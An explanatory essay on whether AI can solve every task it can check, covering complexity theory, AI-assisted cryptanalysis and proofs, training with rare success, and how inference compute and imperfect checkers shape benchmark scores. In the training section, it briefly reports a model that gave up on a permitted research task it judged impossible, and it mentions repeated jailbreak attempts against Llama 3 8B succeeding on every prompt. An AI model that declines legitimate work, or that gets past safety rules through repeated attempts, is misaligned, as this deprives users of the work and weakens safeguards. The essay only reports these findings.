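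P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but it is not known whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. A fast algorithm for any one of tens of thousands of problems in NP, including the Facebook one, would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

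If P = NP and we had an algorithm for NP problems that was fast in practice, a strong form of Wei's law would follow. A computer could solve any task for which it had a quick checking program, as long as the answer was reasonably short. This includes finding Lean proofs of up to a given length. If P ≠ NP, the hardest cases of some checkable problems become impractical to solve as they get bigger, whatever algorithm we use.

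Neither a proof that P = NP nor a proof that P ≠ NP would show whether a particular benchmark will saturate, because P versus NP is about how running time grows with problem size, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, software could still work well on the cases people care about. A proof that P ≠ NP also wouldn't guarantee that encryption is safe, because encryption needs typical cases to be hard, not just the worst ones.

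Whether P = NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, but related questions have been settled. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now gives P ≠ NP a 96% chance. Aaronson had lowered the figure from 97% to 95% after the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long the hardest problems in NP must take to solve.

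Experts disagree about whether a proof that P ≠ NP is near. Fortnow doesn't expect one from people or machines in his lifetime, because it would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and there are no good approaches. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that a proof "is not far". He changed his mind after a series of results of the kind Fortnow considers out of reach. OpenAI had just proved that every method of multiplying large n-by-n tables of numbers needs at least roughly n^2.25 steps, and Aaronson had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

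### A benchmark that nobody can saturate

The usual counterexample to the slogan "if AI can check it, AI can solve it" is factoring, or finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a particular number. Checking an answer takes a single multiplication. If the slogan were true without limits, a developer could train a model until it could factor any number.

A model could write a program that tries one divisor after another, but that would only repeat the slow search computers already do. To get better at factoring through practice, it would need some sign of progress, and a failed guess gives almost none. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. Dividing it by 84 leaves a remainder of 71, while dividing it by 50 leaves a remainder of 1, so judging guesses by their remainders would favor the one farther from a factor. Factoring therefore lacks the continuous reward on Wei's list and isn't a counterexample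 to his narrower forecast about problems with all five properties.

A benchmark could consist of factoring 100 numbers, each 2,048 bits long and the product of two secret primes. RSA-2048, a common encryption standard, uses numbers of this size. Anyone could write the benchmark in a few minutes by choosing the primes and multiplying them, and marking an answer would take a fraction of a second.

Solving even one would be far beyond any budget with published methods. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs) and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, it took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The time that the best published method needs for a large number N grows roughly as

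exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or around a trillion GPU-years. At one dollar per GPU-hour, that would cost about $9 quadrillion, dozens of times the world's yearly economic output.

Hash functions would make an equally hopeless benchmark. A hash function turns any text into a short string of bits, and if the function is good, the string gives no hint of what the text was. The benchmark's author would publish the hashes of random 128-bit inputs and ask for inputs that produce them. A solver could check each guess by computing one hash, but finding an input would take about as long as finding the encryption key.

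Unless someone discovers much better methods, these benchmarks refute the claim that AI will saturate every checkable benchmark on a feasible budget. They also show that having an answer key doesn't prove a task can be solved, because the author got the answers by working backwards. Wei's law is consistent with these benchmarks only if "possible to solve" excludes such tasks by definition.

They would make poor benchmarks, though, because every model would score zero. An author could fix this by including smaller numbers, but the leading models would probably all run the same public software and tie again. Popular benchmarks will rarely look like this, so the counterexample counts much more against the claim that all benchmarks will saturate than against the claim that nearly all will.

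### When assumed hardness fails

Nobody has proved that factoring or inverting a hash is hard. People believe it because experts have tried for decades to find fast ways to do either and failed, but AI has recently weakened that kind of evidence.

HAWK is a proposed method for signing digital messages, meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. It cut the expected work of recovering a key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack.

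The same model sped up the best attacks on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but attacking even that is completely impractical because it requires the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages. For SHA-1, an older hash function, Anthropic reports a gain of less than tenfold. Finding the 128-bit key ten times faster would still take about a trillion years.

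On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped each company separately find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which use different mathematics.

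The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much less computation any attack now needs. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the research didn't break RSA-2048. On that evidence, the imaginary factoring benchmark is still impossible to saturate, but its author couldn't promise that it will stay so.

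These discoveries also vary in how easy they are to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. Nobody can test the AES result that way, because it speeds up an attack that is still infeasible to run. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Finding a faster attack on a cipher may therefore not be a checkable task, even though breaking the cipher is.

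### Why most benchmark tasks are easier than codebreaking

Unlike ciphers, benchmark tasks usually aren't designed to rule out short cuts, and people have already solved most of them, which limits how hard they can be. An expert who proves a theorem in 40 hours (144,000 seconds) can hardly have considered more than a few hundred thousand ideas one after another, a tiny number compared with 2^128. A system with the same knowledge and the same sense of what to try next wouldn't need a vast search either.

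The argument shows only that a short route to the answer exists, not that AI will acquire that knowledge and judgment. It also fails for some answers that people didn't get by reasoning. A chemist may know a compound's melting point because she measured it, and a model can't work it out by reasoning alone if nothing in its training reveals it.

A problem's structure often makes a shorter route to the answer possible. Dividing 8,051 by each prime in order reaches the factor 83 on the 23rd attempt. But someone who notices that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100 can factor it without a search, by writing it as 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The best modern factoring methods are elaborate versions of this trick, which is why factoring an 896-bit number is feasible at all.

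Even problems that are hard in the worst case can have many manageable cases. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on two NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. In 3SAT, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. In the travelling salesman problem, it has to find the shortest tour through a set of points. The best model, o3-mini, solved 96.1% of the 3SAT problems and 56.4% of the travelling salesman problems.

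Part of the gap may come from checking, since a model can test a 3SAT answer against the conditions but can't easily confirm that a tour is the shortest. The scores don't prove this, because the problems also differed in size and kind. Balachandran and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped less as the problems got harder. These are old models, but the results show that knowing a set of problems is NP-hard doesn't help much in predicting how a model will score on it.

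Optimisation has firmer limits. OpenAI's release of 372 results in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for a range of problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee an approximate solution even slightly better than the one a standard technique gives. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can give that guarantee for every case, though one may still do much better on the cases in a benchmark.

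### Open problems that AI has solved

Benchmarks of unsolved problems are a harder test of Wei's law, because no person has shown that there is a short route to an answer. AI has found several anyway. One was a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns repeated distances between points. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. According to the hypothesis, all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

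Brute force can confirm this for only part of the line. In a post on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a project that checked the hypothesis in Lean up to a height of 10^8. The check took more than 240,000 hours of processor time and left infinitely many zeros unchecked. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with Anthropic's AI, that covers all of them.

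The Riemann Hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, and its proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, far too much for anyone to read closely. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the proof is valid and that it proves the right statement. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

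Long proofs aren't always necessary. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of the space in place. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

Other problems have been only partly solved. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how many independent rational solutions it has. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A computer can confirm that a curve has 32 independent solutions. But mathematicians also want to know whether ranks have a limit. Showing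 that they have no limit would require a proof, which nobody has found, because no number of record curves would be enough.

The successes show that AI can do some tasks that no person has ever done. They don't show how common such tasks are, because people hear much more about the problems AI solves than about the ones it doesn't, such as the 63 Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve.

### Training when almost every attempt fails

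A problem may have a short solution that a model never learns to find, because training against a checker doesn't improve the model when every attempt fails.

Training becomes difficult well before the success rate reaches zero. If one attempt in a million passes and the model makes eight attempts at a time, only about one batch in 125,000 contains a success. At one cent per attempt, each success costs $10,000 on average, and one success is rarely enough to teach the model a skill.

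The same point can be put in terms of information. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. A verdict is worth one bit when p is 50%, but only about 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million. The model would need around 47,000 verdicts to get as much information as from one evenly balanced attempt. Making the checker faster helps, but no realistic speed makes up for a probability of 2^−128.

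Developers can get around this by starting with easier tasks, as long as these teach something that carries over to harder ones. Practice on short proofs can help with longer ones, but practice on factoring six-digit numbers probably won't help a model factor a 2,048-bit number, because the model can factor small numbers by trying every divisor, which would take far too long for a large one.

Cryptographers already work up from easier versions of a cipher by first attacking it with some rounds removed. Anthropic reports that Claude can recover a key from 13 rounds of a cipher called LEA in under an hour on a desktop computer, where the best previous attack needed about 2^86 steps. The full cipher has 24 rounds, and the attack doesn't work on it. Success at 13 rounds may lead to an attack on 14, but each further round could be much harder to break than the last.

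Sometimes a model's success rate is near zero because it doesn't try. In Anthropic's first AES runs, Claude concluded that there was nothing to find and wouldn't work seriously. After a researcher complained that models give up on tasks they think are impossible, Claude rewrote its own harness to search for new ideas. It then generated a billion tokens and found the faster attack.

The Riemann hypothesis is good evidence that direct practice isn't always necessary. Nobody could have trained a model on accepted proofs of it, because there weren't any. The skills the proof needed must have come from other mathematics or from work on the problem itself. So a model that never succeeds at a task may still learn to do it through training, if related tasks give it something to learn from.

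### Whether training adds abilities

Researchers disagree about how much this kind of training can improve a model. Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. They found that models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt per problem, but that the original models often solved more problems when both had many attempts.

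An invented example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises its success on A to 60% but lowers B to zero, because it now always tries the approach that works on A. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 0.6 problems on average, while the untrained one solves 0.06. With 500 attempts at each, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, but the trained one can solve only A.

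If training always worked like this, it could not raise coverage above the untrained model's. Developers could make a model succeed more often on checkable tasks it already sometimes solved, but they would need a better starting model to solve new ones.

Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that many of the untrained models' successes were lucky. With hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem whose answer is a whole number, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, the untrained models' advantage disappeared. They used another AI model to judge the reasoning, so some of those judgments may be wrong.

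In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. This is hard to explain by sharpening alone, although a finite number of failures can't prove that the original model's chance of success was zero.

Older results from Balachandran and colleagues suggest that whether repeated attempts produce a correct answer depends on the task. On the science questions of GPQA, GPT-4o, which had no special training in long reasoning, reached 74.2% when a perfect checker picked the best of five attempts, nearly matching the 77.7% that the best reasoning model averaged with one attempt. On 3SAT, GPT-4o reached only 35.1% with five attempts, while o3-mini averaged 96.1% with one. These are different models, and five attempts are few, so the comparison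 doesn't directly test what training adds.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so nearly every solution is already "in" the untrained model, just as it is on the list of all possible texts. By that standard, training that raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a trillion to one in ten only makes an already possible output more likely, but for anyone with a limited budget, it turns a practically impossible task into one that takes about ten tries.

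## How far more compute raises scores

How many tries a task takes depends on the model's chance of success on each one. Call this chance p. If a model makes k independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance of success on each attempt, p, is 1%, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 459. When p is small, reaching a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p attempts, so with p at 0.1% the model needs about 4,600.

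If p is the chance that one attempt solves a task, extra attempts quickly reduce the chance of failure on that task once their number nears 1/p. When p is 1%, going from 459 attempts to 918 cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01%. If every task in a benchmark had the same small p, a model could raise its coverage from 10% to 99% with about 44 times as many attempts, but real benchmarks usually require a far larger increase.

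### Why whole benchmarks improve more slowly

The tasks in a benchmark have very different values of p. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 tasks with a perfect checker, the model's chance of success per attempt might be 10% on 200 tasks, 1% on another 200, and 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% on the remaining three groups of 200.

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved (average) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 10 | 152 |
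| 100 | 348 |
| 1,000 | 547 |
| 10,000 | 745 |
| 100,000 | 926 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

From 10 attempts to 100,000, each tenfold increase adds between 181 and 199 solved tasks, because it makes roughly one more group of tasks likely to be solved. The score rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, although the chance of solving any single task rises much more abruptly.

Brown and colleagues found many curves like this in their 2024 experiments with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage by Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on problems from programming contests. An even smaller model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Many of the curves fitted the formula

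coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly on a set of problems that required Lean proofs.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* treats these results, which show logarithmic returns to compute, as an example of what brute force can do. It compares OpenAI's o1 and o3 with them, but the comparison can't show whether those models did better than brute force, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of its charts.

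The formula raises a puzzle, because the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while the benchmark as a whole follows a much slower power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest problems. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k, so most of the unsolved ones have a p below that. Suppose that near zero, the density of problems with success chance p is C × p^(b−1). The unsolved share after many attempts is then about

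∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share, for example from 40% to 20% and then to 10%. A smaller b means more very hard problems and a slower rise. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that a power law in the average implies this pile-up of problems near zero.

One exception supports the explanation that very hard cases slow the average rise in success. When researchers repeatedly tried to make AI models break their safety rules, success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every prompt had worked within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard cases.

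The shape of the curve therefore depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because designers want tasks of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in neat patterns.

They also use the explanation to forecast scores, by estimating the spread of p from a limited number of attempts and then calculating the rest of the curve. On artificial data, this method's error in the exponent b was about a tenth of the usual method's. But it has to assume a shape for the part of the distribution that nobody has observed. If a model fails a problem 10,000 times, p may be one in 100,000 or zero. All eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried on the programming-contest problems had no successes in 10,000 attempts per problem.

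Independent attempts also can't build on one another. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) cites a test on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where picking the best of 32 answers gave leading models only 31.6% to 38.1% accuracy. The paper argues that models can do better by combining ideas from several incomplete attempts. An agent can do this within one long run because it can see its earlier work.

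### Longer runs on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores rise with longer runs. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model did ten runs of every task, five with feedback on correctness and five without.

The table shows the average gain in score from raising the token limit above the usual one. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the limit, because the sizes of the increases vary widely.

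| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit | Limit tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

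TerminalBench's limit rose by only 37%, so its gain looks small, but per tenfold increase in the limit it gained almost as much as FrontierMath. HealthBench gained almost nothing from a limit 625 times the usual one. The uncertainty on the two largest gains is nearly as big as the gains, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. Ten models had attempted 71 short tasks with up to 50 million tokens each, and five had attempted AISI's simulated network attack with up to 100 million.

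A curve counts as flat here if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in the limit, or about 0.3 points, over the last doubling. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit, as were all ten on the short hacking tasks and three of the five on the network attack. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

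Many runs ended before the model had used all its tokens, because the harness stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. This happened in every HealthBench run without feedback and in 92% of those on SWE-Bench Pro. Many of the flat curves therefore come from models that had stopped producing new answers while they still had tokens left. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback did use up their tokens. A harness that pushed models to try something different might raise the scores further, so McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound.

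### What feedback on correctness is worth

A checker helps the solver most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting answers raised the models' scores by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. Their final scores were about twice their first-submission scores with feedback and about 1.4 times without it.

McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't get this gain by trying each option. Being told that an answer was wrong gave a model a reason to keep looking, but no new facts about chemistry or history. Most of the gain came within 12 or 13 submissions. Someone who asks a model a new question usually has no answer key, so the score with feedback is a poor guide to the accuracy that person will get.

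Without feedback, a model may also abandon a right answer. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. But on SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a working repair kept it, so counting only the last submission gave the same score as counting any correct one.

A checker also affects how best to divide a budget. Splitting the tokens for one long run on Humanity's Last Exam among ten shorter ones raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%, counting a question as solved if any run was right. On FrontierMath, the same split raised the score only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse, probably because the shorter runs had too few tokens for a long argument. The largest gain, from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, is hard to interpret because an AI judge graded the answers with a lot of random error, and the best of ten noisy grades tends to be high even if none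 of the answers is better.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher by solving tasks that older models couldn't, solving the same tasks more often, or using fewer tokens on them. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if at least two of the model's runs solve it. Reliability is the share of runs that solve such a task, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

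Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excludes the network attack because it is a single task. They were also more reliable on all but HealthBench, and more efficient on four. Efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

A model that only becomes twice as efficient reaches the same score on half the budget, but its plateau stays the same. Greater reach raises the plateau. Reliability corresponds most closely to p in the coverage formula, so improving it reduces the number of attempts a task needs.

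The line between reach and reliability depends on how many runs the evaluator's budget allows. Suppose a task counts as within reach only if the model solves it at least twice. A model with a 5% chance of solving the task on each run will miss that threshold in ten runs about 91% of the time, but with 1,000 runs it would almost certainly meet it. Some of the measured gains in reach may therefore be gains in reliability on tasks that older models could already solve occasionally.

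Progress also varies by task. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's companion post reports that, on short hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon at 80% reliability from about two hours to about 14. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

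A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI compared human working times with the fewest tokens any model had needed for a success, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. It found the relationship

tokens ∝ (human time)^a

with a between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. At those values, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens.

AISI's own examples don't fit this. It estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A thousandfold increase from a minute to an hour implies an exponent of about 1.7. Even the smallest increase these figures allow between the two, from just under 10,000 tokens to 1 million, implies an exponent of 1.1.

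The examples may describe typical runs, while the exponent describes those that used the fewest tokens. The time horizons also suggest steeper growth, since increasing the budget 20-fold lengthened the horizon only sevenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5. If that exponent holds for longer tasks, an evaluator moving from four-hour to 40-hour tasks should allow about 30 times as many tokens, not ten times.

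Redwood Research argues that much of this growth shouldn't count as inference scaling, because bigger jobs take people longer too. As long as an agent's cost remains a constant fraction of the human cost, the agent is just doing more work. Beyond some task length, each further improvement takes more tokens than the last, and more capable models can handle longer tasks before reaching that point.

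The spread of task lengths also helps explain why agents' average scores often rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, found that an agent's successful runs at a given task tend to use similar numbers of tokens. Independent attempts would give a much wider spread. If each attempt had a small chance of success, the 95th percentile search would take about 58 times as many attempts as the 5th percentile search. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task is more predictable than that, and a larger budget lets it complete more of the tasks that need many tokens.

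A smooth average is a poor guide to progress on any particular task. In *EdgeBench* (2026), models worked on 134 tasks in 12-hour runs. Progress on single tasks included long standstills, sudden breakthroughs and setbacks, but the averages followed a smooth S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of time.

Jorgensen and colleagues see a way to save money when comparing models. Twenty runs of up to 1 million tokens each were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs at each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, so its maximum token use was more than 1,300 times as high. Finding out what a model could do with the full budget is harder than telling two models apart, and they still recommend longer runs for it.

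### Whether AI gets enough labour

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, Joel Becker and colleagues agree with Noam Brown that low budgets hide what models can do. They use "adequate labor" to mean letting a model use tokens until its score stops rising or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task.

The main example is RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research tasks in machine learning. When METR tested models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers expected scores to level off soon because the models seemed so clumsy. Scores seemed to start levelling off between 12 and 20 attempts, but with more data they kept rising.

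That line shows the best result from a growing number of separate attempts. A single RE-Bench run usually plateaus, but this is a limit of the run and not of the model. The agent can see its score as it works, so a harness could start a new attempt whenever progress stopped and keep the best result.

Becker and colleagues think several other benchmarks have the same problem:

- PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a language model, but some stop after two to four. Longer runs tend to score higher.
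- On PaperBench, the best of three attempts by people with machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but the people had four times as long.
- WeirdML's tasks would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, while agents spend a few dollars at most.

This is good evidence that the comparisons with people are unequal, but not that equal budgets would close the gap. Longer runs on PostTrainBench may score higher because better agents work for longer. When PaperBench came out in 2025, the best models stopped improving after a few hours, so more time might not have helped them. Becker and colleagues expect newer models to make better use of extra time, but haven't tested this.

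A reader replied that the returns from repeated sampling are at best logarithmic and probably somewhat worse. The arithmetic supports this for many tasks. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Returns can be better if a few attempts are far better than the rest and the solver can recognise them.

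The reply can be true even if scores keep rising with spending, because they can rise well past the point where anyone would pay for the next improvement. If each tenfold increase in spending adds five points, for example, a model would need 10,000 times the budget to go from 60% to 80%.

### When an agent should start again

Agents should be able to beat repeated sampling, because they can learn from their mistakes during a run. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Agents Slow Down*, converting results into Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

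On this scale, independent sampling has a known rate of return. Suppose one group contains n attempts at a task and another contains m, all of them from the same model. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the odds that it belongs to the first group are n to m. The difference in Elo is therefore

400 × log₁₀(n/m)

and ten times as many attempts always add 400 points, whatever the task.

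Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code on 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster programs for graphics processors. Each agent had five sessions per problem, with a target of 100 million tokens per session. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget. By the largest budgets, every agent's average gain across the problems had fallen below that rate, and the agents were improving more slowly than if they had started afresh.

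The crossover point suggests how to divide a budget. On a shape-packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three sessions. This scored 264 points higher than one long session, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons. It also scored 355 points higher than ten short sessions.

People may still have an advantage on very long tasks. In a programming contest that ran for days, the agents' progress leveled off within a day, while the top ten human contestants kept improving and overtook them. METR describes a similar "tortoise-hare" pattern, in which agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones. METR suggests measuring an agent by its "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which it still matches a person given the same budget.

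### What makes a curve flatten

With a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, coverage approaches the share of tasks on which p, the model's chance of solving the task in one attempt, is above zero. With a limit of k attempts, the model mostly solves tasks on which p is well above 1/k. Coverage can therefore reach its ceiling only if the model has some chance of solving each valid task, and the hardest task determines how many attempts that takes.

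Without a checker, scores can level off much lower. If a model chooses by majority vote, its score approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is its most common answer. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among 1,000 attempts would almost always pick that wrong answer. This is why voting stopped helping after about 100 attempts in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

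In a long run, extra tokens help only if they lead to something new. An agent that keeps resubmitting the same answer will stop improving its score, even if it could solve the task with a fresh attempt, a hint or a better harness.

When more tokens no longer raise a score, a better model still can. Ruiloba Portilla compared models trained with different amounts of compute. Scoring 70% on GPQA took 1.6 million tokens for models with about a tenth of the training compute and 111,300 for the others. Past a certain point, extra tokens no longer made up for having less training compute.

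A flat curve is therefore weak evidence against Wei's law, which is about what AI will eventually solve. It shows the limit of one model in one harness, and the next model may be able to solve tasks that this one could not. Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which tasks those will be.

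## What goes wrong when the check is imperfect

With a perfect checker, repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. A checker that sometimes passes wrong answers puts a limit on this. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts are right, and that the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

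p / (p + f(1 − p))

If 1% of attempts are right and the checker passes 1% of the wrong ones, 10,000 attempts produce on average 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones that pass. An accepted answer is therefore right only about half the time. A million attempts produce a hundred times as many of both, so the proportion stays the same. If the checker passes only 0.1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right about 91% of the time.

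| Attempts that are right | Checker passes 1% of wrong answers | Passes 0.1% | Passes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

For 99% of accepted answers to be right, the checker's false acceptance rate has to be about a hundredth of the model's success rate. So a checker that is good enough for easy tasks can be useless for hard ones, which need the most attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in Lean on each attempt and submits the first proof that Lean accepts. With 250 attempts, the model would have a 92% chance of submitting a correct proof if Lean accepted no wrong ones, but only about a 50% chance if Lean accepted 1% of them.

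Running the same tests again doesn't help, because a program that passed them once will normally pass them again. A second checker with a 1% error rate would bring false acceptances down to 0.01%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If neither of two sets of tests includes an empty list, both will accept a program that fails only on empty lists.

### Weak models and weak tests

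Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this problem in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They had models write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval and used the benchmark's own tests as the checker. Then they ran the accepted programs through HumanEval+, which has many more tests, to see which ones really worked. They did the same on a second set of simple problems, with at least 50 programs per problem.

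One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers from a list. It also rounded every number down to a whole number, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. The formula predicts this even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass, because a weaker model produces fewer correct ones. In many cases, a single attempt by GPT-4o was more likely to be correct than a weaker model's program that had passed the tests, so the weaker model could not catch up however many attempts it had.

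Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a model should make if a wrong program does harm. They gave a right program a value of 1, gave no accepted program a value of zero, and applied a penalty for a wrong program that passed the check. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even though attempts were free. For some models, a high enough penalty made it best not to try at all.

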